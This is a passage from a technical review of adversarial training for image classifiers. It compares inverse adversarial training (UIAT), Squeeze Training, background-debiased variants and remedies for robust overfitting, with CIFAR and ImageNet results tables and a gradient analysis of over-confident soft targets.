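An even faster variant, the one-off version, generates inverse examples only at epoch 80. Until then, the target is the output on the clean image. The algorithm then computes the outputs on the inverse examples and uses them as fixed targets until training ends. This shortens an epoch to 1.96 minutes on average, with 49.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.11% for full UIAT.

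The one-off version uses clean outputs as targets for 79 of its 100 epochs, even though Dong and colleagues set out to avoid those targets. Some of its benefit may therefore come from freezing a set of soft targets near the end of training, whether or not descent produced them. Freezing the clean outputs at epoch 80 would test this, but they report no such run. They did find that the choice of epoch matters a lot, and that the second half of training works best.

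### Results on CIFAR-10

Dong and colleagues compared several methods on a ResNet-18 with an attack budget of 8/255. One of them, MART, also matches the model's outputs on attacked images to its outputs on clean ones, but gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with labels only | 83.80% | 51.40% | 47.68% |
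| TRADES | 82.45% | 52.21% | 48.88% |
| MART | 82.20% | 53.94% | 48.04% |
| UIAT | 85.01% | 54.63% | 49.11% |
| UIAT, one-off | 84.98% | 54.79% | 49.05% |

UIAT beats TRADES by 2.56 points in clean accuracy and 2.42 points under PGD-20, but by only 0.23 points under AutoAttack. The table gives single figures without error bars. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 49.37% under AutoAttack over seven TRADES runs on the same architecture, which is higher than either UIAT figure. The training schedules differed, so this doesn't show that TRADES is better, but it does mean that a 0.23-point lead is weak evidence that UIAT is more robust.

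The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. UIAT reached 25.73% there under AutoAttack, compared with 24.58% for MART and 23.14% for TRADES. Li, Guo and colleagues obtained a higher result with TRADES, 24.71%, but this is still below UIAT's. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, UIAT scored slightly lower than TRADES under AutoAttack (52.45% compared with 52.62%) but had higher clean accuracy.

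On CIFAR-10, the method mainly helps the high-loss images it was meant to help. When Dong and colleagues repeated the split into halves with one-off UIAT, the accuracy gap between the halves narrowed from 73.6 to 69.4 points. Together with the overall accuracies under PGD-20, this implies that accuracy rose from about 15% to 20% in the high-loss half and by only about half a point in the low-loss half. Part of that improvement might disappear under AutoAttack, as most of the overall gain does.

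UIAT's advantage also depends on the size of the test perturbation. Dong and colleagues trained one-off UIAT and TRADES at 8/255 and tested both with AutoAttack at budgets up to 16/255. UIAT was more robust up to 8/255, and TRADES was more robust above it. They describe this as trading robustness to large perturbations for robustness to small ones. One would also expect higher clean accuracy and a faster decline in robustness at large budgets from training with a somewhat smaller attack budget, although both methods used the same one.

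When the training and attack budgets were both larger, UIAT stayed ahead of TRADES, with 40.61% against 38.55% at 10/255 and 21.82% against 18.70% at 16/255. The crossover therefore doesn't mean that UIAT works only for small budgets.

The class-wide perturbation takes little compute, so it can also be combined with single-step training. Adding one-off UIAT to N-FGSM, a single-step method, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.24% to 49.84% and lengthened an epoch from 48 to 57 seconds. Two other single-step methods gained less than 0.2 points at the same budget. With one of them, RS-FGSM, robust accuracy at a budget of 10/255 was 0.00% with or without inverse examples, so the better targets they provide did not prevent catastrophic overfitting.

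### Squeezing both ends together

At about the same time, Li, Guo and colleagues developed collaborative examples, which come from the same kind of descent as inverse adversarial examples. On an ordinary ResNet-18, 100 descent steps of 1/255 lowered the average loss on CIFAR-10 test images from about 0.2 to almost zero. The loss was harder to lower on adversarially trained networks, probably because it is flatter around each image.

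They first trained on collaborative examples without any attack. They made each collaborative image by taking ten descent steps of size 2/255 on the loss, staying within 8/255 of the clean image, and then penalised differences between the model's outputs on the two images. Robust accuracy rose well above the near-zero level of ordinary training but stayed far below that of TRADES. Flattening the loss in the direction that lowers it evidently also gives some protection against attacks, which raise it.

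Squeeze Training uses both directions at once. For each image it looks for a collaborative example $x'$ and an adversarial example $x''$ within the same budget whose outputs differ as much as possible, and then reduces that difference:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta\max_{x',\,x''}\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\|f_\theta(x'')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x'')\|f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

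In this search, the true class must be at least as probable at $x'$ as at the clean image, and at least as probable at the clean image as at $x''$. At each step, the algorithm compares the clean image with the two current candidates and keeps the ones with the lowest and highest loss. It then moves both along the gradient that increases the difference between their outputs.

UIAT uses the confident output as the target and trains the attacked output to approach it. Squeeze Training treats the two outputs equally, so if the network is far more confident on the collaborative example than on the adversarial one, it can reduce the loss by lowering the first confidence or raising the second. This somewhat discourages extreme confidence, which UIAT's KL term does not do.

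On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Squeeze Training reached 50.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.10% on clean images, compared with 49.37% and 82.41% for TRADES. These are averages of seven runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the AutoAttack figures are less than 0.1 points either way. The gain in robustness is therefore much better established than UIAT's on this dataset. More of the gain also remains under AutoAttack, the stronger test, where the lead over TRADES is 1.13 points, compared with 1.86 under PGD-20.

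One possible reason is that Squeeze Training uses the same measure of difference in the search and in the weight update. When Li, Guo and colleagues used different measures, they saw moderate gradient masking, with higher accuracy under PGD-20 but lower accuracy under stronger attacks. UIAT has such a mismatch, because its attack raises the cross-entropy with the label, while its weight update also includes the KL term. This might explain why so little of its lead under PGD-20 remains under AutoAttack, though neither group tested this.

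### Confidence from the background

A confident output is a good target only if the confidence comes from the object in the image. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) examined this with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a network's decision. As the inverse perturbation grew, the highlighted area spread from the object into the background, as if the network were recognising a sheep by the grass around it. The shift was larger in a network trained with UIAT than in one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

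Their measurement could count parts of the object as background, because they defined the foreground as the region where a network had high activation for the class.

Their remedy, DHAT, blanks out the foreground of the inverse example, computes the logits for the remaining background and subtracts them from the inverse example's logits. The softmax of the result is the soft target. An additional loss term penalizes the inverse example's logits for pointing in the same direction as the background's.

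Some of the same researchers later found that this removes too much. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and removed the backgrounds with a segmentation model. Accuracy dropped sharply for some classes and barely changed or even rose for others. Snow helps identify a snowplow, for instance, but the room around a sewing machine is little help in identifying it.

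Their method, HICAT, therefore subtracts a variable share $w$ of the background logits $\check{z}_B$ from the inverse example's logits $\check{z}$:

$$\check{z}^* = \check{z} - w(x)\,\check{z}_B, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1-g(x)}{2}$$

DHAT corresponds to $w = 1$ for every image. In HICAT a small network predicts the score $g(x)$, which runs from −1 for a harmful background to +1 for a helpful one. It learns from a separate classifier that sees each image twice, once whole and once with noise in place of the object. The score it learns to predict is

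$$b(x) = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}$$

Here $s^+$ is how much more probability the classifier gives the true class on the whole image than on the background alone, $s^-$ is how much less, and $\xi$ is a small constant. One of $s^+$ and $s^-$ is always zero, so the score is close to +1 or −1 unless the other is tiny. A score near +1 means the object adds to the classifier's confidence, which doesn't quite mean the background is helpful. The small network's predictions can still fall anywhere between −1 and +1.

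Luo and colleagues trained models with the three methods under the same protocol on CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the difference between training and test accuracy under PGD-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training–test gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 7.92 points |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 3.51 points |
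| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 2.86 points |

The order is the same on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, where the three methods reached 40.18%, 41.70% and 42.85% under AutoAttack. These results support the view that UIAT's targets have a fault worth correcting. They are weaker evidence that the fault is the background, because HICAT uses a pretrained robust network to locate the foreground and a second classifier to judge the background, neither of which UIAT has.

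Subtracting background logits can also make the target less confident. If the inverse example's logits for cat, dog and deer are 6, 2 and 0, the target gives the cat a probability of 0.98. If the background alone gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, full subtraction leaves 4, 1 and 0, and the cat's probability falls to 0.94. The wrong classes' total probability roughly triples, so some of the improvement may come from softer targets rather than better use of the object.

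## How more steps can turn soft targets into hard labels

A soft target adds something to training only where it differs from the label. Descent steps make an inverse adversarial example more confident, so with enough of them the target could become label-like, meaning so confident that it carries almost no more information than the label. The argument that this harms robustness has three premises:

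1. More descent steps push the probability of the true class towards 1.
2. A target near 1 makes the KL term equal to cross-entropy with the label.
3. The lost information about the other classes lowers robustness.

The steps in this argument are the ones that lower the loss on the inverse example. The number of attack steps used to make the training adversary stays the same.

### How confident the targets get

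On a network without adversarial training, many descent steps lead to near-certainty. Li, Guo and colleagues reached a near-zero loss after 100 steps, which means the true class had a probability of almost 1. Adversarially trained networks were harder to bring to that point. A shortage of steps can't explain this, because 100 steps of 1/255 could cover even the largest budget they tried, 32/255, three times over.

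Inverse adversarial training uses robust networks and an inverse budget that two descent steps can use up. If the loss is close to linear within that budget, the signs of the gradient barely change between steps, so fifty steps produce nearly the same image as two.

In one of the three example images from Dong and colleagues, an airplane, five descent steps raised the odds of the true class from about 2:1 to about 3:1, while a 99% target requires 99:1. The odds for the horse image came closer, rising from 10:1 to 42:1, but the network was already 91% confident on the clean image.

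The number of steps is also a poor predictor of confidence across methods. UIAT updates its class-wide perturbations over tens of thousands of descent steps during training, yet for all three images these perturbations gave less confident targets than five steps on the image itself.

Training with inverse examples may make a network respond to them more strongly. Dong and colleagues observed that a UIAT-trained network tends to classify inverse examples correctly, and concluded that inverse perturbations easily affect it. However, they measured accuracy, not confidence. Confidence can also change during training, so five steps may give quite different targets in epoch 10 and epoch 90.

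The first premise therefore holds for ordinary networks. For robust networks with a small inverse budget, it probably holds for the first few steps and much less after that.

### The KL term with a confident target

The second premise follows from algebra. Let $p$ be the target and $q$ the network's output on the training adversary, with logits $z$. Since $\log q_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the target's probabilities add up to 1,

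$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\log p_i \;-\; \sum_i p_i z_i \;+\; \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

With the target held fixed, the first sum is a constant. The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $q_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

The cross-entropy with the label has the same gradient with $e_y$, the label written as a distribution, in place of $p$. The two gradients differ by $1-p_y$ for the true class and by $p_k$ for each wrong class, so all the differences vanish as $p_y$ approaches 1. The constant also goes to zero, which makes the losses themselves equal in the limit. The full training loss then becomes

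$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} \;\to\; (1+\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

or 4.5 times the cross-entropy when $\lambda = 3.5$.

If the weight update also differentiates through the target, there is a second gradient, with respect to the target's logits. It equals $p_k\big(\log(p_k/q_k) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big)$, which also goes to zero as the target approaches the label, so the conclusion holds either way.

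Suppose there are three classes, with the true one first, and the output on the training adversary is $q = (0.40, 0.20, 0.40)$. The table gives the gradient for each logit. A negative gradient means the update raises that logit.

| Target | Gradient of the KL term | Gradient of the whole loss, λ = 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (−0.20, −0.10, 0.30) | (−1.30, −0.15, 1.45) |
| (0.99, 0.0075, 0.0025) | (−0.59, 0.19, 0.40) | (−2.67, 0.87, 1.79) |
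| Label: (1, 0, 0) | (−0.60, 0.20, 0.40) | (−2.70, 0.90, 1.80) |

The softer target raises the probability of class two and lowers that of class three. The network gives class two less probability than this target does, perhaps because the picture is a cat and class two is dog. The confident target lowers both wrong classes, almost exactly as the label does. Both soft targets give class two three times the probability of class three, but in the confident one the two classes share only 1% of the probability, so the ratio has almost no effect on the gradient.

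The change starts well before the target's true-class probability gets close to 1. If the 3-to-1 ratio stays the same, the KL term stops raising class two once the true-class probability reaches about 0.73. With the label term included, this happens at about 0.66. The airplane's target, at 0.75 after five descent steps, is already past both values. The exact values depend on $q$ and on the ratio.

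This derivation also suggests a limit to the harm. If every target became the label, the method would be ordinary adversarial training with a loss 4.5 times as large. Dong and colleagues measured 47.68% accuracy under AutoAttack for ordinary PGD training with labels, 48.33% for the five-step instance-wise method and 49.11% for full UIAT. Label-like targets should therefore lower accuracy by roughly 0.7 points for the five-step method and 1.4 points for full UIAT.

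These limits are approximate. In gradient descent, multiplying the loss by 4.5 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 4.5 and dividing the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) by 4.5. The label-only network trained without these changes.

### Softness and information about other classes

The third premise is the hardest to test. One reason to believe it is that an attack can move an image close to a decision boundary, where a model should not be certain. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that labels can be unsuitable targets for such images.

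Indirect evidence from methods that use soft targets is mixed. Over seven runs per method on CIFAR-10, Li, Guo and colleagues found that average accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.63% for PGD training with labels, 49.37% for TRADES and 47.49% for MART. TRADES and MART both train the model to match its output on attacked images to its output on clean ones, but only TRADES was more robust than training with labels alone. The methods differ in other ways too, such as the attacks they use and the label terms in their losses.

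On CIFAR-100, the lead of TRADES over label-only training shrank from 1.74 points to 0.11, while MART went from slightly behind to 0.53 points ahead. Having more classes may make a good soft target more informative, since it carries information about more of them, but it also makes bad targets more common. The TRADES network misclassified 42% of clean CIFAR-100 test images.

SGLR, a method designed to improve soft labels by refining them with the network's own predictions, did no better than UIAT in the comparison by Zhang, Weng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-28-10, SGLR reached 52.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.17% for UIAT, and had a larger gap between training and test robustness.

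Label smoothing raises a further question, whether a soft target helps because of what it contains or simply because it is less certain. This technique replaces the label with

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and the second term goes to every class. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. The target treats all wrong classes alike, so it contains no information about which of them resemble the image.

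*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), a study of label smoothing and privacy, reports that smoothing can make a classifier more robust and that negative smoothing can have an even larger effect. With $\alpha = -0.1$, the target is 1.09 for the true class and −0.01 for each of the others, which is harder than the original label. The larger effect from harder targets is the opposite of what the third premise would imply.

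However, the result is weak evidence about inverse adversarial training. The classifiers were not adversarially trained, and the attacks were FGSM, two related gradient-based attacks with up to ten steps, and one that changes a single pixel. Negative smoothing rewards ever larger differences between logits, so the gradient-based attacks may have failed because of gradient masking, which AutoAttack would be more likely to expose.

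### Sweeps over the inverse perturbation

Varying the number of descent steps would test the whole argument, but Dong and colleagues don't report such an experiment. In their supplement, they vary four other settings: the weight of the feature term in the inverse loss, the strength of the averaging across epochs, the epoch at which averaging starts, and the epoch at which the one-off version makes its inverse examples. They explain part of their design by pointing to over-confident inverse examples, but they don't test that explanation directly.

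The closest available test is by Zhang, Weng and colleagues, who trained UIAT with three inverse budgets on CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet-28-10.

| Inverse budget | Clean accuracy, training set | Clean accuracy, test set | AutoAttack, training set | AutoAttack, test set | AutoAttack gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 90.53% | 82.94% | 61.45% | 52.07% | 9.38 points |
| 8/255 | 92.57% | 82.26% | 62.87% | 51.33% | 11.54 points |
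| 12/255 | 94.90% | 81.72% | 65.28% | 50.85% | 14.43 points |

(They label the clean-accuracy columns as accuracy under PGD-10. The test figure of 82.94% is identical to UIAT's clean accuracy in their main comparison, where its PGD-10 accuracy is 58.66%, so the label is probably a mistake. The AutoAttack accuracy and gap in the 4/255 row are also identical to SGLR's in that comparison, where UIAT has 52.17%. Using that figure instead would not change the trend.)

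As the inverse budget grows, the network fits the training images better and the test images worse. One would expect this if the targets were becoming more like labels. The 1.22-point drop in test robustness is also similar to the 1.4 points that UIAT could lose by falling back to labels, although the 1.4-point estimate comes from a smaller network.

But the sweep changes how far the inverse perturbation can go, not how many steps it takes, and the results don't include the targets' confidence. Zhang, Weng and colleagues explain the decline by reliance on the background. The two explanations overlap. If the weight update treats the target as fixed, an inverse example affects training only through the target's probabilities, so any harm from reliance on the background would have to come through them too.

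### Five descent steps against one

Full UIAT takes one descent step per batch and is more robust than the instance-wise version, which takes five steps per image. Dong and colleagues' component comparison, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, doesn't support the idea that the extra steps cause this difference.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
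| Five steps for each image | 83.97% | 53.98% | 48.33% |
| Class-wide perturbation | 85.19% | 53.56% | 47.63% |
| Class-wide, with feature term | 85.11% | 54.13% | 48.47% |
| Class-wide, with averaging | 84.85% | 54.29% | 48.83% |
| Class-wide, with both (full UIAT) | 85.01% | 54.63% | 49.11% |

Switching from five steps per image to the class-wide perturbation alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.70 points. Adding either the feature term or averaging then put the class-wide version ahead of the five-step one, which had neither. A fairer comparison would give the five-step version both parts, but Dong and colleagues don't report that combination.

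Even the first two rows differ in more than the number of steps. The class-wide version also uses twice the step size, shares one perturbation among all images of a class and carries it over from batch to batch, whereas the five-step version starts a new perturbation for each image. Any of these differences could account for the drop or hide a benefit from taking fewer steps.

The drop also fits badly with the idea that softer targets make networks more robust. In the three example images, class-wide targets were less confident than instance-wise ones, but the network trained with class-wide targets did worse under AutoAttack. A soft target can still match its image poorly, which may happen when a whole class shares one perturbation.

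The two additions, the feature term and averaging, support the argument better. Dong and colleagues included the feature term to prevent "extremely high predictions". It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.84 points on its own and by 0.28 points when averaging was already present. Averaging may also limit confidence, because an average of several outputs can't be more confident than the most confident of them. It raised accuracy by 1.20 points on its own and by 0.64 points when added to the feature term.

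The two gains overlap, which could be because both parts limit over-confidence or because both make the targets steadier from one epoch to the next. The results don't include target confidence, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

The feature term isn't always necessary, either. Dong and colleagues left it out to save time when they combined one-off UIAT with single-step training, and N-FGSM still gained 1.60 points.

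### When a confident target is better

Inverse adversarial training exists because some soft targets are wrong, and for those images more confidence in the true class helps. Suppose the output on the training adversary is again (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), but the network misclassifies the clean image, giving the target (0.20, 0.10, 0.70). The gradient of the whole loss is then (0.10, 0.55, −0.65). The update lowers the logit of the true class, which is the first, and raises that of the third, even though the label term alone would do the opposite. A label-like target would strongly raise the true class's logit.

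A small correction is enough to prevent this. The update raises the true class whenever

$$\frac{1+\lambda p_y}{1+\lambda} > q_y$$

which here means a target probability above about 0.23. If descent improved the odds by the same factor as for the airplane, it would raise the true-class probability from 0.20 to 0.28. With the horse's factor, it would reach 0.51. The target no longer works against the label, yet it remains far from certain.

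More descent steps could therefore help on some images and hurt on others. They help to correct bad targets, though most of that benefit may come from the early steps. On images that the network already classifies confidently, further steps mainly remove the little information the target has about the other classes. Robust accuracy would then rise and later fall as the number of steps grows, and the peak would depend on how many clean images the network misclassifies.

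Under AutoAttack, UIAT beat TRADES by 2.59 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.23 on CIFAR-10, where models misclassify far fewer clean images. This fits the idea that correcting bad targets matters. If confident targets were harmful in themselves, UIAT should have lost some of its lead on CIFAR-100, but at a budget of 4/255 its targets may never have become confident enough for the harm to show.

### Separating step count from confidence

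An experiment could test the argument by training the instance-wise method with 2, 5, 20 and 100 descent steps of 2/255. All four settings can reach the edge of a 4/255 inverse budget, so differences in reach would not confound the result, as they do in many sweeps over attack steps. The experiment would hold the attack, the number of epochs and the weight $\lambda$ fixed, and record the true-class probability of every target.

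A second set of networks would use the same numbers of steps but hold confidence constant. For each image, the experimenters would reset the true-class probability to the value $c$ that two steps produce, and rescale the wrong classes to fill the remainder:

$$p'_y = c, \qquad p'_k = (1-c)\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_y} \quad (k\neq y)$$

With $c = 0.60$, this turns the label-like target (0.99, 0.0075, 0.0025) back into (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). If robust accuracy fell with the number of steps in the first set but not in the second, over-confidence would be the cause. If it fell in both, the extra steps would be causing the harm by changing the proportions among the wrong classes. The weight update would have to treat the targets as fixed, so that the inverse examples influenced training only through the targets' values.

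The reverse test would take two descent steps and raise the true-class probability to the level that 100 steps produce. Another test could keep the true-class probability at $c$ but divide the rest equally among the wrong classes. If this worked as well as the original soft target, the benefit would come from softness rather than from information about the other classes.

The differences would probably be small, so each setting would need a test with AutoAttack and several runs. Seven runs, as in the comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues, should be enough to detect a difference of a few tenths of a point. One run of the five-step method takes about 4.7 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, at the speed Dong and colleagues report. The experiment should also include a larger inverse budget, such as 12/255, because at 4/255 the targets after 2 and 100 steps may be too similar to reveal any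 effect.

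## Over-confident adversarial examples and robust overfitting

Ordinary adversarial training uses labels as targets, so over-confident soft targets can't explain a loss of robustness there. Extra attack steps could lower robustness only by changing the adversarial examples used in training, for example by making them too hard to learn from. Most of the relevant research is about the number of training epochs rather than the number of attack steps.

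### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter named and first fully studied robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Past a certain point in adversarial training, further epochs keep lowering the loss on attacked training images but raise it on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

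| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is an average over five epochs with a spread of ±8.9 points, but the fall is much larger than that spread. Networks trained on clean images rarely show such a fall. Their test accuracy usually keeps improving or holds steady long after they fit the training set perfectly.

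Stopping early helped more than the usual remedies for overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped training a smaller network when its robust accuracy on them peaked. That network reached 53.1% on the test set. Networks trained to the end reached 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out part of each image), 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), and 44.8% with the best setting of weight decay. Wider networks were more robust but also lost accuracy late in training.

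The choice of epoch can affect robustness more than the choice of training method. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported there for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, it also lost more than 6 points.

### Do longer attacks make it worse?

Robust overfitting happens within a single training run, and the number of attack steps is the same at the best epoch and the last. Rice and colleagues also found it in single-step FGSM training, separate from the sudden collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require long attacks, though they could still make it worse.

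A direct test would train networks with different numbers of attack steps and compare how much robust accuracy each loses between its best epoch and its last. The sweeps over attack steps don't measure this loss, because Gowal and colleagues tested only the best version of each network and Wang and colleagues tested only the last.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) suggests that more powerful attacks bring more overfitting, but leaves the question open. It treats robustness as a game in which both the attacker and the classifier may choose at random, and trains mixtures of networks, one of which is drawn at random to classify each input. With one to four ResNet-18s, accuracy under a 20-step attack peaked around epoch 101 of 200. With five, it peaked at epoch 198, so robust overfitting seemed to have gone away. But under a stronger attack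 with 100 iterations, the five-network mixture scored 47.6% at epoch 101 and 45.3% at epoch 198.

Both attacks in this comparison were used for testing, though, and the training attack had 10 steps throughout. The result therefore shows that a weak test can miss robust overfitting, but not how longer attacks in training affect robustness. Stronger test attacks don't always show a larger drop, either. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 lost 7.7 points between its best and last epochs under PGD-10 and 8.5 under PGD-1000, but only 5.9 under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three.

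The indirect evidence comes from four explanations of robust overfitting. If one of them is right, we should be able to tell from its mechanism whether extra attack steps would worsen the overfitting.

### Labels that don't fit the attacked image

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* bases its explanation of robust overfitting on the point that a label is too confident a target when an attack has moved the image close to a decision boundary. The network learns the easy images early in training, but later it memorises the labels of the hard ones and test robustness falls.

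Two observations support this. Robust overfitting disappears when the perturbation budget is small, as one would expect if the labels fit slightly altered images well and heavily altered ones badly. The same images are also hard for different networks. When two networks were trained from different random starts and all training images were ranked by adversarial loss, the two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means the networks agree on which of two images is harder for more than 92% of pairs. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the image, though this alone doesn't show that the labels cause robust overfitting.

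The remedy, temporal ensembling, tests the explanation more directly. It keeps a running average of the network's outputs on each clean image, much as UIAT does for inverse examples, and adds a penalty when the output on the attacked image moves away from this average. The network is then penalized less for staying unsure about a hard image than it would be if trained on the label alone. The table compares temporal ensembling with other methods on a ResNet-18 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

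| Training method | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with labels only | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 points |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 points |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 points |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 points |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 points |

Label smoothing softens every label equally and leaves most of the drop in robustness. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training both build their targets from the network's own predictions and soften them by different amounts for different images, which removes nearly all of the drop. To remove most of the drop, then, the softening has to be applied to the right images.

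Co-teaching is evidence against the claim that labels must be softened. It trains two networks with hard labels, each on images that the other has selected as likely to be labeled correctly. Leaving out the images with suspect labels removed most of the drop in robustness, which suggests that the drop depends on whether the network fits those images.

### Hard training images

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranks images by difficulty, measured as each image's adversarial loss averaged over all epochs of a training run. The easiest CIFAR-10 airplanes look alike, while the hardest are varied and atypical. A few of the hardest are ambiguous or mislabeled.

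They then trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs on only 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. With PGD at a budget of 8/255, networks trained on random images showed the usual robust overfitting, and networks trained on the easiest images showed none. Networks trained on the hardest images did barely better than guessing on the test set, even with up to 600 epochs or a different optimiser.

When a network trained on the full dataset, its loss on the easiest tenth of the images fell first. The loss on the hard groups fell fastest late in training, just as robust test error began to rise. The timing fits the explanation, although much else about the network also changes in those epochs.

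A network can still learn from hard images if training stops early. Liu, Huang and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 images and added harder ones until they reached all 50,000. Test robustness at the best epoch kept improving as they added images, so the harm comes from fitting the hard images too closely.

They also compared PGD, which takes many attack steps, with FGSM, which takes one, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of steps. Networks trained with FGSM on the hardest images did much better than guessing and showed no severe overfitting. However, the researchers tested those networks with FGSM and the others with PGD, so part of the difference comes from the tests. They also ranked difficulty separately for each method, so the two "hardest" sets may contain different images.

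Their theory makes the perturbation budget the important variable. In the simpler version, the data form clusters, and $r_k$ measures how far apart the two classes lie in cluster $k$, so a small $r_k$ means hard examples. A linear classifier trained on cluster $l$ has a robust test error of

$$R(r_l,\varepsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the data in cluster $k$, $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$, and $g$ increases with $r_l$. Training on easier examples raises $g$ and lowers the error. As long as the classifiers label most of each cluster correctly, the gap in error between training on hard and easy examples also grows with $\varepsilon$. In a linear model, a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation, so the number of attack steps does not affect the result.

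For nonlinear networks, the Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A lower bound on this constant rises as the training examples get harder, as the perturbation budget grows and as the training loss falls. The link to training loss would explain why robust overfitting appears late in training. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the estimated constant was 12 times as large after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. With a budget of 8/255, it was 39 times as large. These estimates are upper bounds, and probably loose, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

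Hard images also hurt robustness when attacks are short. Liu, Huang and colleagues studied a fast training method that takes one attack step per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's perturbation. Giving hard images less weight raised the method's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%, and giving them softer targets raised it to 51.17%.

### Certainty about training adversaries

*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) examines how networks classify adversarial examples generated from their own training images. At the last epoch, the network classified nearly all of them correctly. At the best epoch, it made more mistakes on them, and its mistakes on training and test images were more similar. In effect, late training produces few adversarial examples that are hard for the network, so it learns little about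 the kind it will face at test time.

They measure this with adversarial certainty, the variance of the logits on an attacked image, averaged over the images:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}\big(z(x_i')\big)$$

If the logits for cat, dog and deer are 4, 0 and 0, the variance is about 3.6. If they are 2, 2 and 0, it is about 0.9.

Their method, DAC, makes two weight updates per batch. One lowers the certainty, and the next is an ordinary adversarial training update on adversaries made with the adjusted weights. These are the results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a network of the ResNet-18 type:

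| Training method | Best epoch | Last epoch | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with labels | 45.71% | 39.66% | 6.05 points |
| PGD with labels and DAC | 48.20% | 42.78% | 5.42 points |
| TRADES | 48.06% | 44.99% | 3.07 points |
| TRADES with DAC | 48.96% | 46.40% | 2.56 points |

DAC improves robustness at both epochs, but it removes only about a tenth of the drop for PGD training and a sixth for TRADES. On a larger network, a Wide ResNet-34, it cuts the drop for PGD training by more, from 6.10 to 3.58 points. High certainty may therefore be a general weakness of adversarially trained networks and only a partial cause of the drop in the late epochs.

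Lowering certainty too far can reduce robust accuracy. In one experiment, a network that had already overfitted was trained for one more epoch with certainty-lowering updates of different sizes. Certainty fell steadily as the updates grew, while robust accuracy rose up to a size of 1.3 and then fell.

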